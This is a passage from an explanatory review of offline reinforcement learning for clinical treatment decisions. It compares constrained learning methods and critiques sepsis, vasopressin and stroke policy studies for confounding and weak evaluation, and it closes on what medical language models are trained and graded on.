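| 0 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 11% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 48% | 73.5% |
| Very large (the clone) | 99.5% | 60% | 73.45% |
| Very large for severe patients, 0 for mild | 99.5% | 0% | 74.95% |

A small λ corrects the overtreatment of mild patients, but the treatment of severe patients then depends on five lucky outcomes. A λ large enough to prevent this leaves the overtreatment in place. No single λ raises survival by even 0.1 percentage points above the clinicians' 73.45%, while a separate λ for each group raises it by 1.5 points.

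*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the same problem in a simulated maze. The recorded moves nearly always led towards the goal in the narrow corridors, but most of them wandered in the wide rooms. Learners with a strong constraint copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms, while learners with a weak one hit the corridor walls. The paper's own method, which lets the policy choose freely among actions that are reasonably common in a given place, reached the goal 80% of the time. Hospital care similarly mixes decisions that nearly all clinicians make the same way with decisions on which they differ.

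Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, train a network to set the strength of the constraint separately for each state. They also apply the constraint only to the better data, such as records with high total rewards. This worked well on simulated robots, but in hospital records the patients with the best outcomes were often the least ill. Imitating only their care could reintroduce confounding by indication.

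### Three ways to limit extrapolation

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two programs on identical data to control a simulated hopping robot. One program collected the data by acting, and the other only learned from it. The second did much worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic value estimates for actions that are rare or absent in the data. When a program can act, it will try an action it overrates, and the result will correct the estimate. A program that learns only from stored records never gets that correction.

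Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, limits which actions the learner may consider. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for a fixed list of options. An imitation model first estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each treatment. The learner then considers only treatments whose probability, divided by that of the most likely treatment, exceeds a threshold τ, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

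In the example above, the ratio for withholding treatment is 0.005 among severe patients and 0.67 among mild ones. Any threshold between these values removes the misleading option for severe patients and keeps the useful one for mild patients, so survival reaches 75%. However, the threshold applies only to proportions, so a treatment that clinicians gave to two of five similar patients passes as easily as one they gave to 400 of 1,000. The method also excludes rare treatments even when they are better.

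On Atari video games, batch-constrained Q-learning beat the other offline methods tested. It did at least as well as the program that generated the data would have done without its deliberate random moves. The researchers compare the method to robust imitation learning, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding the program's occasional mistakes rather than from finding better strategies.

Conservative Q-learning keeps every treatment available but lowers the estimated value of those the learner favours more than clinicians did. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to prevent overestimates like the one that valued a learned sepsis policy above a policy under which nobody died. After one update, the new value is:

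Q_new(s, a) = Q_target(s, a) − α · [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1]

Q_target is the value that ordinary Q-learning would assign, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a policy that withholds treatment from everyone in the example, the penalty is 199α for severe patients and 1.5α for mild ones. With α = 0.01, the penalty lowers the value of withholding treatment by 199 percentage points for severe patients, which rules it out, and by 1.5 points for mild patients, for whom withholding remains the better choice.

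Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the method does not overestimate its policy's value. The required α shrinks as the number of records grows. Luo, Xie and colleagues show that if the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q), a common form of the penalty equals the negative log-likelihood of the recorded decisions, which is what behaviour cloning minimises. The method therefore adds a cloning objective to Q-learning, with α in the role of λ.

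In ordinary Q-learning, taking the maximum can spread one extrapolated value to earlier decisions. Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*) addresses this by replacing the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values, calculated only from recorded treatments. A setting of 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, and settings close to 1 approach the value of the best recorded treatment.

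With a setting of 0.9, the estimate for mild patients in the example is 89.3%, close to the 90% they would achieve without treatment. For severe patients it is 60.9%, because five lucky outcomes among 1,000 have little effect on the estimate. These estimates would then serve as training targets for earlier decisions.

The final policy comes from a weighted form of cloning, in which decisions with better estimated outcomes count more:

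maximise E[exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)]

V(s) is the expectile estimate for state s. With β = 0, the last step is plain cloning, and a large β favours the recorded treatment with the highest value. The solution is the formula given earlier for the combined objective, with β = 1/λ. Implicit Q-learning protects the value estimates from extrapolation, but its last step still applies one λ to all patients.

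Some of these methods do well on simulated patients, whose outcomes researchers can measure directly. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares them on a benchmark with eight settings. Standard care averaged 29.9 and a cloned policy averaged 15.7. A method that adds a cloning penalty to its value objective scored higher than standard care, and conservative Q-learning scored highest. But some methods without careful safeguards did not beat the simpler baselines.

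Limiting each treatment separately may not be enough over a long stay, because a series of choices that are each common can still leave a patient in a condition that the records hardly cover. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues therefore also restrict the learner to courses of illness and treatment that resemble recorded ones, and add limits on measurements such as vital signs. They estimate from sepsis records that their policy would reduce mortality by 78% compared with clinicians' treatment. Adjusting fluids and vasopressors is unlikely to help that much, so the figure more likely reflects errors in the estimate.

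A penalty can also make a policy easier to explain. *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (2022) penalises each difference between the coefficients of the new policy and those of the clinicians' policy, so that only a few differ. A clinician could then review a short list of changes. In the paper's simulations, the penalty lowered the policy's average value, as expected.

### Hidden confounding remains

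All these restrictions deal with treatments that are rare in the records. A hidden confounder can still distort the comparison between two common treatments. For example, when severity is left out of the original invented records, treatment appears to lower survival by 22.5 points.

Batch-constrained Q-learning would allow both options at any threshold below 1, because clinicians used them equally often. Conservative Q-learning would still withhold treatment unless α exceeded 0.11, and implicit Q-learning would have many recorded examples of both options to learn from. All three would tend towards treating nobody, which gives 65% survival, compared with 68.75% for the clone. In the combined objective, every reduction in λ moves survival from 68.75% towards 65%.

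Pace and colleagues point out that ordinary measures of uncertainty miss this bias because it does not depend on the amount of data. The guarantee for conservative Q-learning has the same limitation, since it covers only errors that shrink as records accumulate. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) tests conservative Q-learning on a simulated hopping robot. The recorded controller had access to the angle of the thigh joint but the learner did not, and its value estimates were unreliable. Kallus and Zhou's method also stays close to a baseline, but to guard against a stated amount of hidden confounding rather than a shortage of examples.

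*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) illustrates this danger in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. A conservative Q-learning policy for drugs that prevent blood clots appeared slightly better than current practice, by 0.0069 on the study's reward scale (p = 0.048). Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) and the E-value from 4.7 to 18.4. As its title indicates, the paper warns that such a gain can come from confounding, even though it looks like strong evidence of benefit.

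### Choosing among clinicians' most common treatments

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler compromise in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They train a decision tree to predict clinicians' choices. The tree sorts patients into groups using a few readable questions, such as which drug they took last and how active their disease is. The basic policy gives each patient the most common treatment in their group. Another version chooses among the k most common treatments in proportion to how often clinicians used them. A third version uses outcomes, picking whichever of those k treatments had the best average result in the group.

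They tested the policies on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who had eight treatment options, and on 11,482 patients with sepsis during their first 24 hours of treatment. The arthritis score is 10 minus an index of disease activity, averaged over visits. The sepsis score is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The table gives scores estimated by weighted importance sampling and averaged over 50 random splits of the data, with effective sample sizes in brackets.

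| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 (779) | 71.6 (2,297) |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (406) | 74.1 (64) |
| Three most common, in proportion to use | −0.5 (639) | 75.1 (629) |
| Best average outcome among the three | 3.2 (17) | 85.3 (7) |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (7) | 83.0 (19) |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 (6) | 67.3 (7) |
| Random | 1.7 (1) | 97.9 (2) |

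For arthritis, the most common treatment improved the disease index by an estimated 1.8 points compared with clinicians. For sepsis, a score of 74.1 corresponds to 87.1% survival, compared with 85.8% in the records. The score varied widely across splits of the data, with the middle half of results between 66.8 and 82.9. The policy that used all three common treatments had a similar score and ten times the effective sample size.

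Changing k isolates the effect of staying close to practice, and the outcome-guided version shows the effect of using outcomes to choose treatment. With three candidates, using outcomes raised the estimated sepsis score by about 10 points, but the effective sample size fell from 629 to 7. Random treatment again scores well, with an apparent 99% survival rate in sepsis, so the other scores based on very few patients, including those of the two constrained Q-learning methods, are also weak evidence.

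The better-supported gains still depend on the records containing every confounder. Suppose the tree predicts that an arthritis patient will stay on the same drug, but the doctor notices an unrecorded problem and switches drugs. The patients who stayed would then be healthier than their records show, and a policy of keeping everyone on the drug would look better than it is. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors could inflate estimates of the outcome-guided policy's benefit, and the same can happen with the policy that follows the majority. Clinicians can read the tree's questions and say what is missing. The tree also predicted arthritis treatment better than a neural network that used each patient's full history.

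### A language model proposes and a critic selects

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes R-LLMC, a system that combines imitation and outcome learning using two models. The first is a four-billion-parameter language model trained to predict clinicians' doses from a written list of a patient's measurements. It answers with two digits from 0 to 4, one for vasopressors and one for fluids. Restricting it to these digits gives an exact probability for each of the 25 combinations, which a free-text recommendation would not provide.

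Every four hours, the system draws eight proposals from these probabilities. A separate critic, trained on survival with a version of implicit Q-learning, gives each proposal two value estimates. The system sets aside any proposal whose estimates differ too much, unless that would remove all eight, and selects the remaining proposal with the highest value. Another language model writes an explanation only after the selection, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the dose.

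The number of proposals, N, controls the critic's influence, as λ does. With N = 1 the system is a clone, and a larger N gives the critic more influence. If the combination the critic scores highest has a 5% probability under the clone, it will be among eight proposals 34% of the time. If its probability is 0.1%, it will be among them less than 1% of the time. However the critic scores the proposals, the policy's divergence from the clone cannot exceed log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.2 for eight proposals.

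Pei and colleagues trained the system on MIMIC-III, a database of American intensive-care records, and kept 500 patients for testing. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with later outcomes discounted slightly. R-LLMC scored 0.881 and the clinicians 0.667 by a doubly robust estimate, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
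| Clinicians | 0.567 | 0.667 |
| Language model before training on clinicians' decisions | 0.308 | 0.181 |
| Language-model clone | 0.583 | −0.108 |
| R-LLMC | 0.685 | 0.881 |
| Numerical clone | 0.583 | −0.481 |
| Numerical clone with critic | 0.711 | 0.880 |
| Critic alone | 0.684 | 0.931 |

By fitted Q-evaluation, training on clinicians' decisions brought the language model up to about the clinicians' level, and adding the critic raised the estimated value by another 0.1. A small numerical network that replaced the language model did at least as well when the critic selected among its proposals, so the gain does not come from the use of language. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the language model's role is to present the inputs and recommendations in clinical terms.

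The critic had about the same estimated value as R-LLMC when it chose freely among all 25 combinations. The proposals therefore did not raise the estimated value, but they kept the policy closer to recorded care. The evaluation had to cap 92% of the importance ratios for the critic alone, compared with 47% for R-LLMC.

Even so, the evidence for the 0.214 gain is weak. R-LLMC's effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The gain also relies on the doubly robust estimator, which clearly failed for the two clones. Its estimates for them are below zero, which would mean that more patients die than survive when clinicians are copied, yet about 85% of the test patients survived. If stays kept their present average length, R-LLMC's score would imply about 98% survival, which is not credible either.

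R-LLMC also scores higher under fitted Q-evaluation, by a smaller margin of 0.118. This only partly confirms the gain, because the doubly robust estimate uses the same outcome model. The 95% interval treats that model as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from fitting it. The gain also depends on the Markov assumption, which here means that 20 recorded variables capture everything relevant about the patient.

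Pei and colleagues also tried the language model at a Beijing hospital. They retrained a critic on local records and limited how far each policy could depart from local practice. Among 571 patients, the estimated gain was 0.058, but the interval (−0.043 to 0.172) includes zero, so there may have been no benefit.

Neither hospital's analysis can rule out hidden confounders. In the invented records that omit severity, 99.6% of sets of eight proposals would include at least one to withhold treatment. The critic mistakenly rates withholding treatment above giving it, so the system would treat almost nobody.

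## Have policies learned from outcomes been shown to beat clinicians?

Many learned policies have scored higher than clinicians when evaluated on past records, but only testing on new patients can show whether a policy improves care. A retrospective study uses records to estimate how patients would have done under the policy. A feasibility study runs the policy in a hospital, on a few patients or without affecting treatment, to see whether it works in practice and appears safe. A patient-outcome trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without the policy and compares results such as survival.

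Most of the evidence is retrospective. Zhao observes that acute-care studies commonly derive policies from one or two intensive-care databases and compare them by estimated value or agreement with clinicians. Such work can identify promising treatments and rule out policies that the data do not support. Zhao sees a problem when researchers describe a high estimated value as clinical improvement.

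### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors to patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They used 48 variables to sort patients' conditions into 750 states, divided treatment into 25 dose combinations and looked for the policy with the highest 90-day survival. They built 500 versions, kept the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

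Using weighted importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival). The policy would have given less fluid than clinicians did and used vasopressors more often (30% of the time versus 17%). They concluded that the AI policy's treatments had a reliably higher value on average than the clinicians'.

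If we ignore the discount for time, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 92% survival. In the test hospitals, 83.6% of patients survived to leave hospital, so the policy would have had to prevent about half of all deaths just by changing the doses of fluids and vasopressors. The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, but Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when the recommended doses were random.

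In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the original paper's 500 versions, which is hard to believe. They attributed this to importance sampling, in which deaths among the sickest patients don't count against a policy that recommends something their clinicians did not do.

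They also objected to the four-hour time steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers on a vasopressor within one step, an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

Jeter and colleagues asked for the code but did not receive it, so they built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. This version's estimated value implied 30% mortality, compared with 40% in the records. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

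Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the rebuilt version used different patients and a different model, and that including only patients who received both drugs removed the difficult decision of whether to start one. These criticisms are fair, but they do not explain why giving no drugs scored so high.

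They answered that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only untreated patients, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy could not have benefited in the same way because it gave more vasopressor than clinicians did. But in answering this way, they conceded that the estimator can rank a plainly bad policy above clinicians. The AI policy could still have benefited from this weakness if the few patients whose treatment matched it throughout were more likely to survive for other reasons.

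As further evidence, the reply reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That may be enough to estimate the effect of one decision, but the average patient had about 14 decisions. Even if clinicians chose the recommended treatment half the time at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would receive it all 14 times. The reply also reported that the team's simulation of usual care predicted 22.47% mortality, almost exactly the recorded 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the results of clinicians' decisions, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for other decisions.

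Komorowski and colleagues replied that the clinicians had themselves tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg in the patient with low blood pressure for more than ten hours, with little or no increase in vasopressor. The researchers thought external factors probably explained this. If so, the reason for the treatment was missing from the database, and the learner could not take it into account.

They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. Later work examined whether it could become one. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarizes a study of whether the system could be used in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data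 by the sixth hour.

The team then moved towards live use. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry entry, describes a first study, XP1, in which off-duty clinicians saw batches of patient data. Because these clinicians were not treating the patients, XP1 could test the software and the safety of its advice but not its effect on survival. XP2 was designed to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. Running on live data is evidence only of feasibility unless the study also compares patients' outcomes with and without the system.

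### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to find a rule for a narrower decision, when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Clinicians first give norepinephrine to raise blood pressure. If the pressure stays too low, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows blood vessels, but the best time to add it is uncertain. The study covered 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals, all already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers developed the rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

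Each hour, the model used the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 current measurements to decide whether to start vasopressin. In the outside hospitals, the model would have started it in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The model would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 rather than 0.37 µg/kg/min) and slightly sooner after the onset of shock (4 rather than 5 hours).

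The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California test patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could have been much worse or much better than the clinicians.

These points are hard to interpret because the reward combined several outcomes. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 appraisal on a critical-care website, death subtracted 20 points and each hour survived added 1. An improvement in the organ-failure score added 3, and improvements in blood pressure, blood lactate or norepinephrine dose added 1 each. The appraisal notes that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours can score the same as one who dies after 44 hours.

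Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore also looked at deaths in hospital. They checked whether the clinicians' action matched the rule in each hour, and weighted patients to adjust for recorded confounders. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

However, the data did not include the source of the infection or when clinicians brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. A team that controls the source quickly may also start vasopressin promptly. Its patients would survive more often, and their treatment would match the rule more often, even if the timing of vasopressin made no difference.

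The study's E-value was 1.46 for the estimate and, by the same calculation, about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval. Prompt control of an infection could plausibly be linked that strongly to both survival and care that matched the rule. Such a confounder would exaggerate the rule's benefit, because it makes adherence more likely and death less likely. The paper instead describes a confounder that raises both adherence and mortality, which would make the rule look worse than it is.

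The researchers ran two falsification tests, looking for effects where they expected none. One checked whether matching care was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.44. This is weak reassurance, because severe illness makes death more likely in odd and even blocks alike, so a study badly confounded by severity could still pass.

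The other test replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. The odds ratio for death was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). But the true effect of the two-hour rule is unknown. If starting vasopressin early saves lives, this rule might save some too. It showed no benefit, which could mean that the learned rule's individual timing matters or that early vasopressin does not help much.

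The main result also weakened when the researchers changed the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, outside hospitals | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, adding hospital and unit characteristics | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Later rewards discounted more heavily | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
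| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

The third row uses an hourly discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. A reward 24 hours away counts for 29% of its full value instead of 79%, so some change in the rule is understandable. The two-hour result is harder to explain, because whether vasopressin helps should not depend on the length of the time steps in the analysis. These analyses make the odds ratio of 0.81 look less reliable than its narrow interval suggests, though they do not prove that the rule is useless.

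Kalimouttou and colleagues found that three rules simpler than their model did worse than clinicians, but Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABC’S of AI* that these rules started vasopressin too late. One started it only above a norepinephrine dose of 0.7 µg/kg/min. They suggest testing a threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min, or starting six hours after the onset of shock. If either rule did as well as the model, hospitals could test it in a trial more easily and would not need reinforcement learning at the bedside.

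### What trials and other emulations found for vasopressin

Randomised trials have compared vasopressin with norepinephrine, but they did not test the OVISS rule. VASST, published in 2008, assigned 778 patients to vasopressin or norepinephrine in addition to their existing vasopressors. Within 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VANISH, published in 2016, tested vasopressin as an initial treatment in 409 patients. Mortality was 30.9% with vasopressin and 27.5% with norepinephrine, again with no clear difference.

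Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. They consider the OVISS benefit larger than they would expect from this evidence. The trials don't rule out a benefit from better timing. In VASST, patients with less severe shock may have benefited more from vasopressin, although the evidence for a difference between severity groups was weak (p = 0.10).

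Two preprints emulate trials of vasopressin timing using hospital records. *Effect of Early Adjunctive Vasopressin Initiation for Septic Shock Patients* used the g-formula on 3,105 patients. It estimated 30-day mortality in intensive care at 18.45% if clinicians started vasopressin within six hours and 19.34% if they did not give it. The relative risk was 0.95 (0.93 to 0.98), and the benefit appeared larger at low norepinephrine doses. This supports the direction of the OVISS result, but the estimated reduction in mortality is less than one percentage point.

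*Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* found much larger effects. Starting vasopressin within six hours rather than between six and 24 hours was associated with mortality 9.1 percentage points lower in one database and 5.4 points lower in another. However, it included only patients who received vasopressin within 24 hours, so someone who went without it for the first ten hours and then recovered on norepinephrine alone would not appear in the late group. Leaving out such patients makes waiting look more dangerous than it is, because clinicians who wait do not yet know which patients will recover.

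That study also used two of the three outside databases that OVISS used, so its agreement with OVISS is not independent confirmation. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before clinicians use the rule at the bedside. Such trials would directly compare patients whose clinicians receive the rule's recommendations with patients whose clinicians follow their usual practice.

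### A stroke registry and a disappearing gain

In the stroke study mentioned earlier, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026), Kihun Rhee took the unusual step of trying to make an apparent gain disappear. Rhee used records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals to learn a policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

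Rhee estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation because importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 94. The larger of the two gains reported earlier, 0.0101, came from a reward that also penalized deterioration soon after the stroke.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability and subtracted its prediction from the reward, so that the learner would not confuse a good prognosis with a good treatment. After a similar subtraction for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025, and the interval included zero. Rhee attributes the original gain to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the reward reflected how ill patients were at the start.

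However, subtracting a prognosis should not change the comparison between two policies. Let R^π be a patient's reward under policy π, and let b(X₀) be any prediction based only on characteristics recorded before treatment. Then:

E[R^π − b(X₀)] = E[R^π] − E[b(X₀)]

The last term is the same for every policy because treatment cannot change what was true before it began. The subtraction therefore lowers the policy's value and the clinicians' value equally.

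In the invented records that include severity, for example, 58% of severe patients and 89.5% of mild ones survived under the clinicians. If we subtract these rates as the prognosis, the clinicians' value becomes zero. Treating only severe patients then gives 60 − 58 = 2 points for severe patients and 90 − 89.5 = 0.5 for mild ones, or 1.25 on average. This is the same advantage as before, 75% against 73.75%.

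Subtraction does not remove hidden confounding either. If the records omit severity, treating nobody appears to raise survival by the same 11.25 points with or without the subtraction, although it would lower survival. If calculated correctly, Rhee's gain would be the same before and after adjustment, whether or not it was confounded, but the results changed a great deal.

| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
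|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome and early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Prognosis subtracted from the three-month outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Prognosis subtracted from both | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year outcome | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| Prognosis subtracted from the one-year outcome | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

Part of the change between the first two rows may be genuine, because Rhee changed the definition of a good outcome as well as the prognosis. The original three-month reward had an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery, and the adjusted reward dropped both.

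This does not explain the other changes. The third row differs from the second only in subtracting a predicted risk of early deterioration, yet the estimate rose by 0.009, almost as much as the original gain. The one-year rewards also have no extra terms for death or recovery, and subtracting the prognosis there removed the entire gain of 0.0133. These shifts suggest that the estimation errors are about as large as the effects Rhee was trying to measure.

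Rhee also appears to have retrained the policy for each reward, so the estimates in the table may come from several policies rather than from one policy measured in several ways. Perfect learning would produce the same policy each time, because subtracting the same amount from every treatment's value does not change which treatment is best. But a neural network trained on a different target can learn a different policy.

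Another possible explanation is that the prognosis model may have subtracted part of a real benefit. The paper calls the model's inputs baseline features, but its description of the data suggests that they included disability at discharge and length of stay. Suppose a drug leaves a patient less disabled at discharge and therefore less disabled three months later. The model would predict the better result from the discharge score, so the adjusted reward would not count that improvement as a benefit of the drug.

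Rhee's check is still useful, though for a different reason than the paper gives. Differences in prognosis explained about 70% of the variation in three-month disability, so a value model has to fit a large pattern that is irrelevant to the choice of treatment. A small error in that fit can look like a treatment effect. Subtracting the prognosis should make the problem easier without changing the answer, so if the answer changes, that suggests the estimates are unreliable.

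The original E-value of 18.4 was not strong evidence against confounding. Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, so it grows as the estimate becomes more precise. Under a different assumption about the standard error, the same gain had an E-value of 302. An ordinary E-value for an estimated effect depends on the size of the effect, not the sample size.

Even the original gain corresponds to only about 0.06 points on the disability scale, far below the one full point that the paper uses as the smallest difference that matters to patients. There may also have been little room for improvement, since more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, already received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend. The study provides no good evidence that its policy would beat these clinicians, but it cannot show how much of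 the apparent gain came from confounding.

### How often observational estimates match trials

The largest tests of observational methods have compared their results with trials of single drugs. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), by Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, reports results from the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which used American insurance claims to emulate 32 randomised trials. The correlation between effect estimates from the trials and from the emulations was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the claims data could reproduce closely, and 0.53 for the other 16.

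The 2026 comparison of 106 pairs described earlier found the same pattern. These results show that careful analysis of records often gives roughly the right answer when the data suit the question.

These results are less encouraging for learned treatment policies, partly because so few of the 106 pairs concerned intensive care. Also, researchers running an emulation choose two treatments in advance and compare them, whereas a policy learner searches a vast number of possible rules, which invites maximisation bias.

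Emulations can also correlate highly with the trials despite a consistent error. If every emulation made the newer drug look ten points better than it was, the correlation could still be perfect. That error would matter little for ranking drugs by their effects, but a great deal for deciding whether a policy beats clinicians by two or three points.

### What prospective tests have shown

The review by Frost and colleagues found that prospective trials are rare, and retrospective studies continue to appear. For example, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a steroid-dosing policy on one American database and validated it on another. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* likewise describes most AI models for intensive care as still in development or validation.

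*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) reports one of the best-known prospective tests. A policy developed from hospital records was used to guide insulin doses for 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose.

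This trial goes beyond the retrospective studies because real patients received the recommended doses and had their outcomes measured. It shows that the system can work on a ward under supervision. But the trial had no control group, and glucose often falls once patients are in hospital and staff adjust their insulin, whoever chooses the dose, so the result does not show that the policy did better than the patients' doctors would have. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal uncommon harms, and the trial did not measure long-term outcomes such as kidney disease or survival.

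Some prospective studies avoid the confounding in old records by randomising treatment during learning. Zhao describes micro-randomised trials of mobile health programs, which repeatedly randomise whether a participant receives a message, such as a suggestion to go for a walk. The researchers know the probability of sending each message, so hidden reasons for sending it cannot distort the comparison. These trials give much better causal evidence than hospital records, but they often measure an immediate response, such as physical activity, instead of lasting health. The method is also better suited to low-risk messages than to vasopressor doses.

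Showing that a learned policy saves lives in intensive care would take a large trial. If 40% of patients die under usual care and the policy would reduce this to 36%, a trial would need about 4,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If clinicians followed the advice only half the time and mortality fell only to 38%, the trial would need about 18,600. The VASST trial had 778 patients and the VANISH trial had 409, so even a well-run trial of the usual size could miss a benefit that would matter to many patients.

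## What are medical language models trained and graded on?

The AI Clinician and OVISS each cover a narrow decision about doses or timing. Clinicians and patients can ask a language model about almost any treatment, but its training may contain very little evidence about which treatment would have left a patient better off. The quality of its advice depends partly on what its developers trained it to do.

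### Imitation, approval and benefit

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of books, websites and research papers, and sometimes clinical notes. Many then train it in the same way on example answers written by clinicians. Both steps are imitation, with the same objective as behaviour cloning.

In a later step, people score the model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn higher scores. Clinicians may say which of two answers they prefer, or they may use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reviewer or another model marks whether the answer meets it. Such scores measure approval, so they are a good guide to patient benefit only where the people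 who wrote the criteria know which treatment works.

| Training signal | What the model learns | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| General text and clinical notes | To continue the text as its writers did | Imitation |
| Clinicians' example answers | To answer as those clinicians did | Imitation |
| Ratings and rubrics | To give answers that experts or users score highly | Approval |
| Patient outcomes | To prefer treatments that appear to lead to better results | Benefit, if the comparison is fair |

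Few language models learn from the last signal. The critic in R-LLMC, the sepsis system described earlier, is an exception.

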